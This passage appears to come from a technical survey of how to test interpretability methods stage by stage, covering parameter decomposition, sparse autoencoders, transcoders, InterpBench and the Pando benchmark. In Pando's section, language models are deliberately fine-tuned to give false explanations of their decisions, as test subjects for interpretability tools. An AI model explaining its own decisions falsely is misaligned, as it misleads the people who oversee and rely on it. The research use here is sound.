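Suppose a third invented pipeline scores 1.00 in the scorer run, 0.80 in the grouping run, 0.85 in the decomposition run and 0.79 in the joined run. If grouping and decomposition errors were independent, the joined score would be about 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. The actual score is higher, either because both stages fail on the same mechanisms or because one stage's errors compensate for the other's.

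In other pipelines, stages often fail on the same inputs. Rayner, Carter and colleagues, in *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*, tested a system that translated spoken English into Swedish. Multiplying the stages' success rates predicted an error rate of 53.5%, but the actual rate was 46.2%. Sentences that the speech recogniser got wrong were also harder for the grammar stage. It could analyse only 63.7% of them even when given the correct text, compared with 89.5% of the sentences that the recogniser got right.

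Comparing the runs mechanism by mechanism shows which explanation is right. Here is how the third pipeline could reach 0.79 in each case:

| Number of mechanisms | Shared failures | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the grouping run | 20 | 20 |
| Missed in the decomposition run | 15 | 15 |
| Missed in both | 14 | 3 |
| Missed in at least one | 21 | 32 |
| Missed in at least one, but recovered in the joined run | 0 | 11 |

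If the pipeline recovers a mechanism from learned subcomponents but misses it when given the true ones, that is a sign that one stage's error is compensating for another's. For example, α might be so low that the grouping algorithm would merge two columns that should stay separate. But if the importance predictor misses some of the inputs that need both columns, the columns seem less related and the algorithm keeps them separate. Fixing only the predictor would then lower the joined pipeline's score.

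If the joined run scores higher than the grouping run, some mechanisms must be like this. If it scores higher than the decomposition run, the labels usually contain a mistake, since the pipeline has found better groups than the supposedly correct ones.

Correcting an early stage can make the final output worse, as happened in the captioning system. When workers corrected only the verbs in the word list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. The drop is about seven images and could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues give an example of the cause. The word list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses wrongly included "computer". After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the next stage gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

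*Beyond Localization* (2026) found similar losses in three programs that repair software bugs. Success rates rose to between 39% and 43% when the programs were given each bug's location, but each program also failed on some bugs that it had fixed without help. Some of these losses may be random variation between runs. VPD's grouping algorithm also makes random choices, so a tester should repeat each run several times before concluding that a mechanism shows compensation.

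Grouping can also hide an error that an ablation test would otherwise detect. If the cancelling parts J and −J both have an importance of 0, VPD's algorithm puts them in its group of never-active subcomponents, where they add up to zero. Ablating whole components then doesn't reveal them, although ablating the two parts separately would. The tester should run the ablation test before and after grouping.

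However, a lower error after grouping is not always a bad sign. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that ablating two parts of one component independently is a stricter test than ablating them together, and may be stricter than necessary.

### A diagnostic order

A fault in the scorer or in the ground truth can affect every run, so the tester should rule those out first.

| Check | Symptom | Next test |
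|---|---|---|
| Scorer | The scorer run is below 1.00 | Score a copy of the written answer with one known error at a time |
| Ground truth | The network's output changes when it uses only the true subcomponents that the answer marks as needed | Repeat the independent checks of how the toy model works |
| Decomposition | The decomposition run is low | Match the learned subcomponents to the true ones, count the extra ones, and try other random starting points |
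| Grouping | The grouping run is low | Compare the cost of the correct groups with the cost of the returned groups |
| Join | The joined run misses mechanisms that both runs with a single substitution recover | Compare the learned activity table with the true one |

Even if the scorer run gives a perfect score, the tester should still score answers with known errors, because a broken scorer might give every answer 1.00. On the small identity model, leaving out one column or halving its size should reduce the score to 5/6, and merging two columns should reduce it to 4/6.

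This test also shows how small an error the scorer can detect. On the two-layer residual network, if the 50 parts of the output block are equally large, leaving one out changes the block by only about 14%, which the 20% rule would miss.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) applies the same idea to the scoring programs of a benchmark for AI agents. The researchers inserted seven kinds of defect, one at a time, to see whether eight checks would detect them. The checks detected every kind on all three scoring targets. But the defects came in 21 variants, and the paper notes that the result differs when counted by variant, so testing one example of each kind of error isn't enough.

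The scorer run can't reveal a wrong ground truth, because it compares the written answer with itself. To check the ground truth, the tester has to put the written answer into the network, keep the subcomponents the answer marks as needed, ablate the others by random amounts, and see whether the output changes.

If the grouping run scores low and the returned groups have a lower cost-function value than the correct groups, the fault is in the cost function or in α. If the returned groups have a higher value, the search failed to find the better grouping.

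Sometimes no grouping algorithm can succeed, because the activity table lacks the necessary information. Ng describes a self-driving car that drives worse than a person, even though each of its modules does as well as a person given the same input. Its planning module receives the positions of cars and pedestrians but not the lane markings. Ng recommends redesigning the pipeline rather than improving a module.

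### Mismatches at the join

If VPD's algorithm finds the right groups from the true activity table but the wrong ones from the learned table, something in the learned table must be responsible. The tester can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

Bushnaq and colleagues use an activity threshold of 0.1 when they collect example passages for labelling, ten times the default for grouping subcomponents. Weak activity can therefore place a subcomponent in a group without appearing in the examples used to label it. Regrouping with a threshold of 0.1 shows whether this matters.

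**Negligible importances.** Unused subcomponents often have tiny, meaningless importances, so counting the inputs on which a subcomponent is active at all doesn't show whether the network uses it. Bushnaq and colleagues instead average each subcomponent's importance over many inputs and plot the averages on a logarithmic scale, where a sharp gap usually separates used subcomponents from unused ones. The tester should also look at each subcomponent's largest importance, because one that is fully needed on one input in 10,000 has the same average as one with an importance of 0.0001 on every input.

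Unused subcomponents that stay in the table can block correct merges, because VPD's cost function counts them toward a group's rank. In the large identity model, columns 3 and 4 merge when α is below 4.7. If three unused subcomponents have already joined column 3, the two columns merge only when α is below about 1.9.

The activity table should come from the same kind of inputs as the written answer. If the tester collects activity by switching on one feature at a time, for example, features 3 and 4 of the large identity model never occur together, so the table gives no reason to merge their columns. The activations should also come from the intact network, because VPD's importance predictor learned from its activations and may make mistakes when parts of the network are missing.

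If none of these changes helps, the tester can replace the computed importances with those from the written answer, as in the decomposition test, and rerun the grouping. If the pipeline now recovers the mechanism, the fault is in the decomposition step.

### A joined test on an induction-head model

The two-layer transformer that Christensen and Smith decomposed contains an induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, the head predicts "B" after the next "A". The model has one head per layer and processes sequences of 64 tokens. In each layer, the query and key matrices determine which positions attend to which, and the value matrix determines what information moves between them.

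The expected two-step circuit passes information from the first special token to the target token, then to the final special token. The original SPD predicts importances separately at each position, so Christensen and Smith added a small attention network that lets the predictor use the rest of the sequence. The table gives the average number of active subcomponents at each position and the number of different subcomponents used overall.

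| Matrix | First special token | Target token | Final special token | Random position | Different subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Layer 1 key | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 | 1 |
| Layer 1 value | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 query | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 key | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 value | 0 | 5.05 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Christensen and Smith judged the decomposition a success because activity appeared largely where the two-step circuit requires it, and because removing all but a few subcomponents barely changed the output (the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was only 0.0001). They also tested the first step directly by leaving out the target token's positional information before the query matrix, which reduced that token's attention to the special token from 1.0 to 0.09.

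The close match in output is weaker evidence than it looks. Christensen and Smith measured the match with each multiplier set exactly to the predicted importance, and they had trained the decomposition on that same measure. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that a method trained this way can easily get an almost perfect score without capturing more of the network's computation.

The attention patterns also match much less closely in the first layer (KL divergence 0.385) than in the second (0.002). The first-layer mismatch might be harmless if it occurs at positions that don't affect the answer. Measuring that layer's attention at the target token alone would show whether it is harmless.

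Christensen and Smith recognised the two steps by comparing the activity with the circuit they expected, without running a grouping algorithm. They call their evaluation "qualitative and task-specific" and say that ground truth is hard to establish even for small transformers.

A stage-by-stage test would begin by writing down the groups, for example one for each step. The following result, which Christensen and Smith did not calculate, comes from applying VPD's corrected cost formula to the averages above, with α = 3.5 and the 11 value subcomponents used equally often.

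| Source of the groups | Groups |
|---|---|
| Written answer | Layer 1 query, key and value; layer 2 query, key and all values |
| VPD's grouping of the expected activity | Layer 1 key and value; layer 1 query with layer 2 key and all values; layer 2 query |
| VPD's grouping of the measured activity | Layer 1 key; layer 1 value; layer 1 query with layer 2 key and all values; layer 2 query |

The grouping algorithm fails even when given the expected activity, so a better decomposition wouldn't help. It joins the first layer's query to parts of the second step because they are active at the same position. The activity table doesn't record which positions attend to which, much as Ng's planning module has no information about lanes. A redesigned table could count a query as active together with the keys and values at the position it attends to most.

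Using the measured activity adds another error by splitting the first layer's key and value into separate groups. The value subcomponent is active at one position per sequence, but the key subcomponent is also active at about 11 others. Either the importance predictor is wrong, or the written answer is incomplete because the network needs those extra keys to keep the target token from attending to the wrong positions. The tester can check by removing the key subcomponent at only the extra positions. If the target token's attention stays the same, the predictor is wrong. If it changes, the tester should correct the written answer before scoring anything else.

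## Applying the same separation to sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders decompose a network's activations instead of its weights, but the pipeline around them has similar stages. In symbols, an autoencoder turns an activation vector a into a reconstruction â:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b) + c)

â = W_dec f + b

Each entry of f is a latent. Its column in W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to â, and b and c are learned offsets. Training reduces the difference between a and â while limiting how many latents are active at once.

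In the first stage, the sparse autoencoder learns the latents. In the second, researchers group latents that jointly represent one thing, such as the day of the week. In the third, a person or a language model describes each latent or group in words.

### Learning latents from synthetic activations

Testing the first stage doesn't require a network. A tester can choose some directions as the true features, add up a few of them at a time, and train an autoencoder on the resulting vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do this with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their program makes each activation vector as follows:

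1. Draw a random number for each feature, with some correlation between features. A feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features.
2. Give each present feature a random strength.
3. Remove any feature whose parent is absent. For example, "dog" can occur only with "animal". If several children of one parent are present, keep only one.
4. Multiply each remaining direction by its strength, then add them up with a fixed offset.

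Each vector contains 34 features on average. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because autoencoders for real language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

The benchmark scores directions and activity separately, much as we scored subcomponents and causal importances separately. For directions, it pairs latents with true features one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarities, whereas MMCS allows one latent to be the best match for several features. For activity, the benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles and calculates F1, which combines precision and recall. Another score, uniqueness, shows whether many latents match the same feature.

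The best type of autoencoder, the Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers trained on the ground-truth labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain enough information to do better.

Knowing the true features also made it possible to detect a failure in Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. These had the best reconstruction of all the types but scored poorly on directions and activity. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, reconstruction improved while both other scores fell, apparently because the autoencoder was using the accidental overlaps to fit the data. On a real language model, where only reconstruction can be measured, this would have looked like progress.

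Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the errors to the autoencoders and their training, since the features here are linear directions. The shortage of latents could explain some of the errors, though, because an autoencoder can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several features in one latent. A shortage can't explain the failures in an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who gave the autoencoders exactly as many latents as features. They also made every feature equally common and set the right number of active latents, but three of the four types of autoencoder still recovered almost none of the features. One of these three found 3 of the 3,200 features, although it explained about 67% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible.

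Neither result gives a general ranking of autoencoders. Matryoshka was best in the first benchmark but among those that failed in the second, where the features overlap much more. By our calculation, a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.36 in the second benchmark, compared with 0.15 in the first.

The scores also need testing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds a perfect autoencoder to the comparison, built from the true directions and activity of the first 4,096 features. Scoring this autoencoder is the scorer run from the previous section. The paper also includes deliberately damaged autoencoders, such as one with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. A score that depends only on when latents are active can't detect that damage.

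### When one latent takes over part of another

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included parent and child features partly because earlier work had found a failure called absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. A small example shows why training encourages absorption.

Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions d_a and d_g, each with strength 1 when present. Animals appear in 10% of inputs and dogs in 4%, always together with "animal". The correct autoencoder has one latent for each feature and uses both on every dog input. An alternative has these two latents:

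- The first is active when d_a · a − d_g · a is above zero, and adds d_a.
- The second is active when d_g · a is above zero, and adds d_a + d_g.

On a dog input, the first latent is inactive and the second supplies both directions. The autoencoder reconstructs every input perfectly and uses an average of 0.10 latents per input instead of 0.14, so training favours the wrong solution.

| Latent | Cosine with its true feature | F1 for that feature |
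|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.75 |
| "Dog" | 0.71 | 1 |

The first latent has the right direction but is inactive on 40% of the animals. The second is active on exactly the right inputs but has the wrong direction. A tester who checked only directions or only activity would find just one of these errors.

### Grouping latents into circles

Some features may need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) count a feature as multi-dimensional only if it can't be split into parts that are independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude together would not count as one multi-dimensional feature if they varied independently.

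To find such features, they group latents with similar directions. An autoencoder that has to represent a circle with few active latents will probably spread many latents around it, each covering a short arc. Neighbouring latents then point in similar directions, and a chain of neighbours links the whole circle.

They tested this on synthetic data before applying it to language models. Each data point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. They trained an autoencoder with 64 latents, then ran a standard clustering algorithm set to find two groups. The groups matched the two circles exactly.

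The test does separate the stages to some extent, because Engels and colleagues first checked that the active latents lay almost exactly in one plane or the other. The grouping algorithm therefore had nearly correct input. But it was an easy test:

- The algorithm was told the number of groups.
- The planes were perpendicular, so latents from different circles had a cosine similarity of about 0.
- The two circles never occurred together.
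- There were no one-dimensional features that should have stayed ungrouped.

They then used the same algorithm to sort about 25,000 latents from GPT-2 Small into 1,000 groups. They looked through roughly 500 of the groups and found circles for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century. An automatic score for multi-dimensional features ranked these 9th, 28th and 15th among the 1,000 groups.

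The autoencoder for Mistral 7B, a larger language model, had 65,536 latents, too many for that algorithm. Engels and colleagues wrote a simpler one, which links each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removes links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and returns each group of latents that remains connected. They report no synthetic test of this version. They varied its settings and found that the weekday group survived over a reasonable range, but they compared each result with the group they had already found, so this shows that the result is stable but not that it is correct.

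Better evidence for the weekday group comes from changing the model's activations. Mistral answers questions such as "Two days from Monday is" correctly in 31 of 49 cases. Its answer shifted toward another day when the activation was moved to that day's position in the plane found by grouping. The shift was nearly as strong as with a plane fitted directly to the weekday activations. The group is therefore useful for controlling the model, but this doesn't show that the algorithm found every group it should have.

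Even the shape of the weekday feature is in dispute. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly toward Tuesday on the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines whether such points reflect movement around a ring or whether the preceding words shift the activation for other reasons. It takes text excerpts ending in a weekday and replaces that weekday with each of the seven in turn, leaving the earlier words unchanged. Such a dispute is hard to settle in a language model, but a tester who generates the activations knows whether they contain a ring.

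### Direction and activity can give opposite groups

Similarity of direction is not always the right affinity for grouping latents, because latents that belong together can be perpendicular, like the two halves of the identity matrix in earlier sections. When Engels and colleagues gave an autoencoder only two latents for a single circle, it used both on every input and shifted the circle so that both activations stayed positive.

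The weekday circle could therefore produce opposite results depending on how the latents cover it. Seven latents could each represent one day, with directions evenly spaced around the circle, or two perpendicular latents could together represent all seven days.

| Latents | Cosine between neighbours | Active together? | Grouped by direction, cutoff 0.5 | Grouped by co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
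| One per day | 0.62 | Never | Yes | No |
| Two for the whole circle | 0 | Always | No | Yes |

A test set for grouping latents should include both cases. It can use latents written by hand, so that no autoencoder training is needed.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests an affinity that could handle both. It uses an Ising model to give each pair of latents a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two latents are active together more often than the rest of the model predicts, and negative if less often. A strong coupling of either sign counts as evidence that the two latents belong together.

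The test used 128-dimensional data made from mixtures of known manifolds, which are curved, low-dimensional shapes such as circles. The couplings formed blocks that matched the true manifolds, even when the autoencoder used too many or too few latents to represent each one compactly. This test is harder than the one with two perpendicular circles because several manifolds could occur in the same activation vector.

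Negative couplings will be hard to measure for rare features, however. If two unrelated latents are each active at 0.1% of text positions, they coincide about once in a million positions, so seeing none in a million is weak evidence that the latents exclude each other. The test should include some rare synthetic manifolds, like the rare columns in the test of VPD's grouping algorithm.

Grouping also can't recover features that the first stage missed. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) finds that autoencoders can slightly lower their error by covering a manifold with more latents, which may leave too few for rarer features. A grouping algorithm could join the extra latents correctly and get a perfect score even if the rarer features were missing.

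### Transformers with known overlapping circuits

Synthetic activations don't come from a network, so they can't show whether a latent corresponds to something a network uses. One proposal is to train a transformer in which several known circuits share the same neurons, then test autoencoders on its activations.

Evan, a researcher working with Garriga-Alonso, built such models and described them in a LessWrong post. The models are trained with Gupta and colleagues' strict interchange training, which forces chosen parts of a network to perform chosen steps. The four tasks are checking whether parentheses balance, checking whether there are more left than right parentheses, removing a letter that repeats the one before it, and removing every letter that has appeared earlier.

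Evan first trained a transformer on each task separately to check that it could learn the intended steps, then combined tasks in one network. A token at the start of each input identifies the task, the circuits use separate attention heads, and several circuits pass through the same layer of neurons.

Evan also changed the training to swap the activations of each unassigned part with a probability of 50%, so that it sometimes disrupts all of them at once. Gupta and colleagues swapped the activations of one unassigned part at a time, which might let two unassigned parts compensate for each other.

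The trained models are public, but Evan did not train autoencoders on them or check whether any neuron serves more than one task, so the part of the proposal that matters most here remains untested. Two circuits can share a layer but use different neurons in it. A tester could check for shared neurons by silencing one neuron at a time and seeing whether performance drops on both tasks.

The task token also makes the test easier than it should be. Each input uses only one task, so an autoencoder could learn a latent for each task token and appear to have separated the circuits. A harder version would require two tasks on the same input.

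Evan himself raises the further problem that if an autoencoder doesn't find the expected features, either the autoencoder failed or the training didn't produce the intended structure. The known structure covers only whole layers and attention heads, as in Gupta and colleagues' models, so a tester would have to establish the directions inside a layer independently before concluding that the autoencoder was wrong.

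### Correct outputs from a different computation

A transcoder, the layer replacement compared with VPD earlier, has latents that are supposed to show how the layer computes its output, whereas an autoencoder's latents only have to describe what an activation contains. This raises a further difficulty, because a transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation from the layer's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example of this from Anthropic's interpretability team.

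The layer computes the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

With ordinary random inputs, most of them zero, the transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the transcoder's training data. The transcoder developed an extra latent of the form

p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

If λ = 1 and b = 2, then p · x is 3 on the repeated input, so the latent has a value of 1 and correctly outputs (1, 1, 1) in the first three places. The layer itself needs three neurons for this input, so the transcoder saves two active latents. On an input with only x₁ = 1, p · x is 1 and the latent stays off.

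A small change to the input reveals the difference. Assume that the other latents are silent near p, as they roughly were after training.

| First three inputs | The layer's output | The extra latent's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

Each of the layer's outputs depends only on its own input, but in the transcoder, lowering the first input lowers all three outputs. The transcoder has memorised a data point that the layer treats like any other. The same latent would have been right if the layer had memorised that point too, so a tester has to know what the layer does to judge whether the latent is right.

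The effect requires both repetition in the training data and a penalty on active latents. Olah found that these two factors together determined how much the transcoder memorised. As a partial remedy, he added a penalty for any difference between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output changes per unit change in each input. Near p, the layer's Jacobian for the first three inputs is the identity matrix, whereas the extra latent's Jacobian has a 1 in every position.

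The penalty removed the memorising latent, but the directions of the latents for the three inputs were still slightly wrong. Olah describes all of this as preliminary. He also expects superposition to add noise to the Jacobian of a real layer, so a perfect match might not be desirable.

The extra latent resembles the lookup table that SPD's random ablations are meant to prevent. Parameter decomposition has some additional protection because its parts must add up to the network's weights, while a transcoder can use any weights that give the right output.

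Errors can also involve several layers. A cross-layer transcoder has latents that read from one layer and write to several later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model of Boolean logic to show that such a transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. The transcoder's output still matches the model's, but the explanation omits the intermediate steps.

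### Describing latents, and which stages have accepted scores

An automated interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent is active. A high score shows that the description fits the latent, but not that the latent is a real feature of the network. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with autoencoders in which they fixed some of the weights at random values or kept the directions close to random ones. These scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

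Such scores can't replace tests of the first stage. The synthetic benchmarks can't test descriptions, because their features have no meaning in words. A tester could instead use a network with known steps, give the describing model the true activity of one step, and check whether it names that step correctly.

| Stage | Sparse autoencoders | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the parts | Public benchmark with thousands of features; standard scores for directions and activity | MMCS, length ratios and ablation tests on small networks |
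| Grouping the parts | Tests on a few synthetic shapes; no standard score | Adjusted Rand index and AUC, mainly from Mayner's comparison |
| Describing the parts | Widely used scores that barely separate trained from partly random latents | Labels from a language model; no test against known meanings |

The first stage has the best-established scores for both methods. Parameter decomposition is arguably ahead on grouping, since Mayner compared ten affinities against known labels with a common score. Someone testing the grouping of latents could use the same scores unchanged.

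Tests of the first stage are larger for sparse autoencoders, with 16,384 known features compared with about 100 mechanisms in the largest residual networks. But those networks compute something, so a tester can ablate a part and see what changes. Synthetic activations feed into no later computation, so an autoencoder can pass without showing that its latents would affect what a network computes.

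## What success on a toy model says about a real network

Success on a toy model shows only that a method works when the toy model's assumptions hold. Failure on a fair toy model is strong evidence against the method, because toy models are easier than real networks. A method that can't find the mechanisms of a small network probably won't find those of a language model.

A hypothetical example shows why a pass and a failure differ in value. Suppose that 95% of the methods that work on language models pass a certain toy test, but so do 60% of those that don't work. If a tester initially gives a method a 50% chance of working, a pass should raise that to 61% and a failure should lower it to 11%. If only 20% of the methods that don't work could pass, a pass would raise the chance to 83%. Toy models built to provoke a particular failure are valuable because fewer bad methods pass them, which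 makes a pass stronger evidence.

Some toy models are unfair tests because they contain difficulties that real networks don't have, such as the severe interference that made APD brittle on the smallest superposition network. Before rejecting a method, a tester should remove any difficulty that may be artificial and see whether the method still fails.

### Assumptions that may break

Someone testing a method on a toy model decides how many features are present at once and can tune the method to match. Nobody knows the right number for a language model. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD, text positions needed an average of 19 subcomponents in the second layer and 92 in the fourth. Those figures might be correct, or they might result from the penalty on causal importance.

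Toy models also contain few mechanisms. A correct decomposition of the three-layer residual network has 357 subcomponents, which form about 64,000 pairs. The language model's 9,972 subcomponents form about 50 million pairs. If a grouping algorithm wrongly joined one pair in 10,000, it would make about six errors on the toy model and 5,000 on the language model.

In most toy models, features occur independently of one another and often enough to measure. In real text, the topic of a passage makes many features occur together, and some mechanisms may appear only once in a million words.

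Researchers often tune a method's settings until it gives the known answer. A tester can estimate how much this tuning helps by choosing the settings on one toy model and scoring the method on another without changing them. SPD might do badly on such a test, since its published penalty coefficients vary widely between toy models.

### Training a realistic network to keep a known circuit

Tracr and InterpBench, both introduced earlier, offer a middle ground between toy models and real networks. Tracr turns a program into transformer weights, which gives a known circuit in an unrealistic network. InterpBench uses that circuit as a template for training a more realistic one. Gupta and colleagues call the procedure strict interchange intervention training, and it works as follows:

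1. Compile a short program with Tracr.
2. Create an untrained transformer with up to four attention heads per layer, where compiled networks usually have one or two. Assign each compiled head to a random head in the same layer, and each compiled block of neurons to the block in the same layer. Some heads are left without a step.
3. Draw two inputs, a base and a source. Run both networks on the base, but give one assigned part the activations it would have had on the source. Penalise any difference between the two outputs.
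4. Make the same kind of swap in a part of the new network that has no assigned step. Penalise any departure from the correct answer for the base.
5. Run the new network on the base without a swap and penalise wrong answers.
6. Add up the three penalties, adjust the weights to reduce the total, and repeat with new inputs.

For example, one program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One step marks each "x" with a 1, and a later step averages the marks. For the base input "xab", the output at the last letter is 1/3. If the tester replaces the base's marks with those from the source input "bxx", the compiled network outputs 2/3. The new network must also output 2/3 when the tester swaps the part assigned to marking. If the tester instead swaps an unassigned head, the output must stay at 1/3.

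Gupta and colleagues checked the circuits with two kinds of ablation that they had not used in training. When they replaced a part's activations with their average, only parts in the circuit affected the output. When they used zeros instead, parts outside the circuit also affected it. The strict penalty allows this because an unassigned part can still add a constant to the output, which is removed by zeros but preserved by the average. They concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", although many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

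The new networks seem more realistic. Their weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network, and removing the parts that a circuit discovery method rejects has a more similar effect on their accuracy.

### How circuit discovery methods scored

A circuit discovery method searches for the connections between heads and layers that a network uses for a task. Gupta and colleagues tested five on the 16 main models:

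- ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) intervenes on connections and keeps those that matter.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts to switch off. One version works on heads and layers, and the other on connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each connection's effect from gradients. A variant averages the gradients over several points, a technique known as integrated gradients.

The score was the AUC for ranking connections in the circuit above those outside it. ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients did best, with no significant difference between them. Plain EAP did poorly. ACDC beat subnetwork probing on heads and layers (p ≈ 0.0004) and would score higher in about 74% of random pairings of their results. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits found by hand, showed little difference between those two methods.

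Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that fails on it won't work on the largest language models either. That claim is too strong for the gradient methods. The trained models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they were perfect on the validation data, and the small gradients might explain why plain EAP and subnetwork probing did badly. A language model never reaches perfect accuracy, so these failures may not show that the two methods would fail on one.

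*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) later used the same models to test a new method, CircuitLasso, by counting the connections it got wrong. CircuitLasso made as many errors as EAP with integrated gradients on 11 of the 16 models and differed by one error on the other five. Missed connections made up 81% of its errors, compared with 75% for EAP with integrated gradients and 72% for plain EAP. People who use these methods should therefore expect missing connections more often than spurious ones.

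*MIB* (2025), a larger benchmark, includes a network trained in the InterpBench style and scores connections against that network's known circuit. For models without a known circuit, it measures faithfulness, which is how well the network still does the task when everything outside the proposed circuit is ablated.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses models with known circuits to test the faithfulness metric itself. It compares circuits of equal size that the same method found on the same task. For ACDC's circuits on InterpBench, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 8.4% of comparisons when ablation replaced activations with those from other inputs. When ablation replaced them with zeros, the figure was 51.9%, no better than chance. A high faithfulness score on a real language model therefore means little unless the tester knows the type of ablation is sound.

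InterpBench tests only part of an interpretability pipeline. The methods start with heads and layers as the parts and select the connections between them, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can find the right parts. Each network also performs a single task, so the methods don't have to separate the mechanisms for different tasks.

### Pando: known rules in a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) gave up knowledge of the circuit to use a real language model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions according to a hidden decision tree. In one scenario, the model is given ten fields describing a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it. The tree uses between one and four of these fields.

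The study used 720 models, 20 for each combination of four tree depths, three scenarios and three kinds of explanation. Some models learned to explain their decisions correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some only to answer yes or no.

For each model, GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs, the model's decisions on them, and the output of one interpretability tool on the same inputs. It then writes a rule for the model's decisions. GPT-4.1 uses the rule to predict the decisions on 90 other inputs, and the table gives the percentage it predicts correctly.

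| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (black-box baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

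The gradient tool measures how strongly the decision responds to small changes in each field, and relevance patching refines this method. The logit lens treats a layer's activations as if they were the model's prediction. Only the two gradient-based tools beat the baseline in every column. Asking the model to explain its decision works better than any tool when its explanation is correct.

The baseline is weaker than it could be, though. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a vote among them. Without using the model's internals, it scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three columns, about the same as the gradient tool. The program has an advantage because it searches only for trees, and the rule is a tree. Even so, part of the gain from gradients may come from offsetting GPT-5.1's difficulty in working out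 rules from examples.

### What Pando cannot locate

Pando's main score is end-to-end. The autoencoder's score depends on at least five steps: the latents, the choice of the most relevant ones, their written descriptions, GPT-5.1's rule and GPT-4.1's application of it. A score near the baseline doesn't show which step failed. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy reflects both a tool's quality and GPT-5.1's ability to use it.

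They therefore also scored whether GPT-5.1 named the right fields. For models without explanations whose trees use four fields, relevance patching raised this score from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The tool helped GPT-5.1 find the fields, but the process then failed because the rule also needs the right thresholds. Accuracy alone would have made relevance patching look almost useless on these trees.

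Another analysis examined the tools' scores before GPT-5.1 saw them. After controlling for which field was scored and what value it had, whether the field was part of the rule explained a further 56% of the variance in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% for the logit lens and the autoencoder tools. Nearly half of the variance in the logit lens's scores came from which field was scored. The logit lens therefore gave GPT-5.1 little information about the rule.

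A tester could separate the remaining steps by oracle substitution, which replaces a step's input with the correct answer. Giving GPT-5.1 the true list of fields would show how much accuracy it loses by getting thresholds wrong, and giving GPT-4.1 the true rule would show how many errors it makes in applying it. A tester can't do this for the autoencoder's latents, because nobody knows how the fine-tuned weights implement the tree. Pando's ground truth is the rule the model follows, and a network can implement the same rule in many ways.

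### Why these benchmarks should not become leaderboards

Zhong and colleagues invite other researchers to "climb Pando", meaning to improve their scores on the benchmark, as developers do with tests of language models' capabilities. This calls for caution, because a high score on an interpretability benchmark could come from a peculiarity of how its models were made. A model trained in a realistic way may not have learned the intended algorithm, and forcing the algorithm on it may make it unlike a natural model. Capability tests don't have this problem, because a correct answer to a maths question is correct however the model learned to give it.

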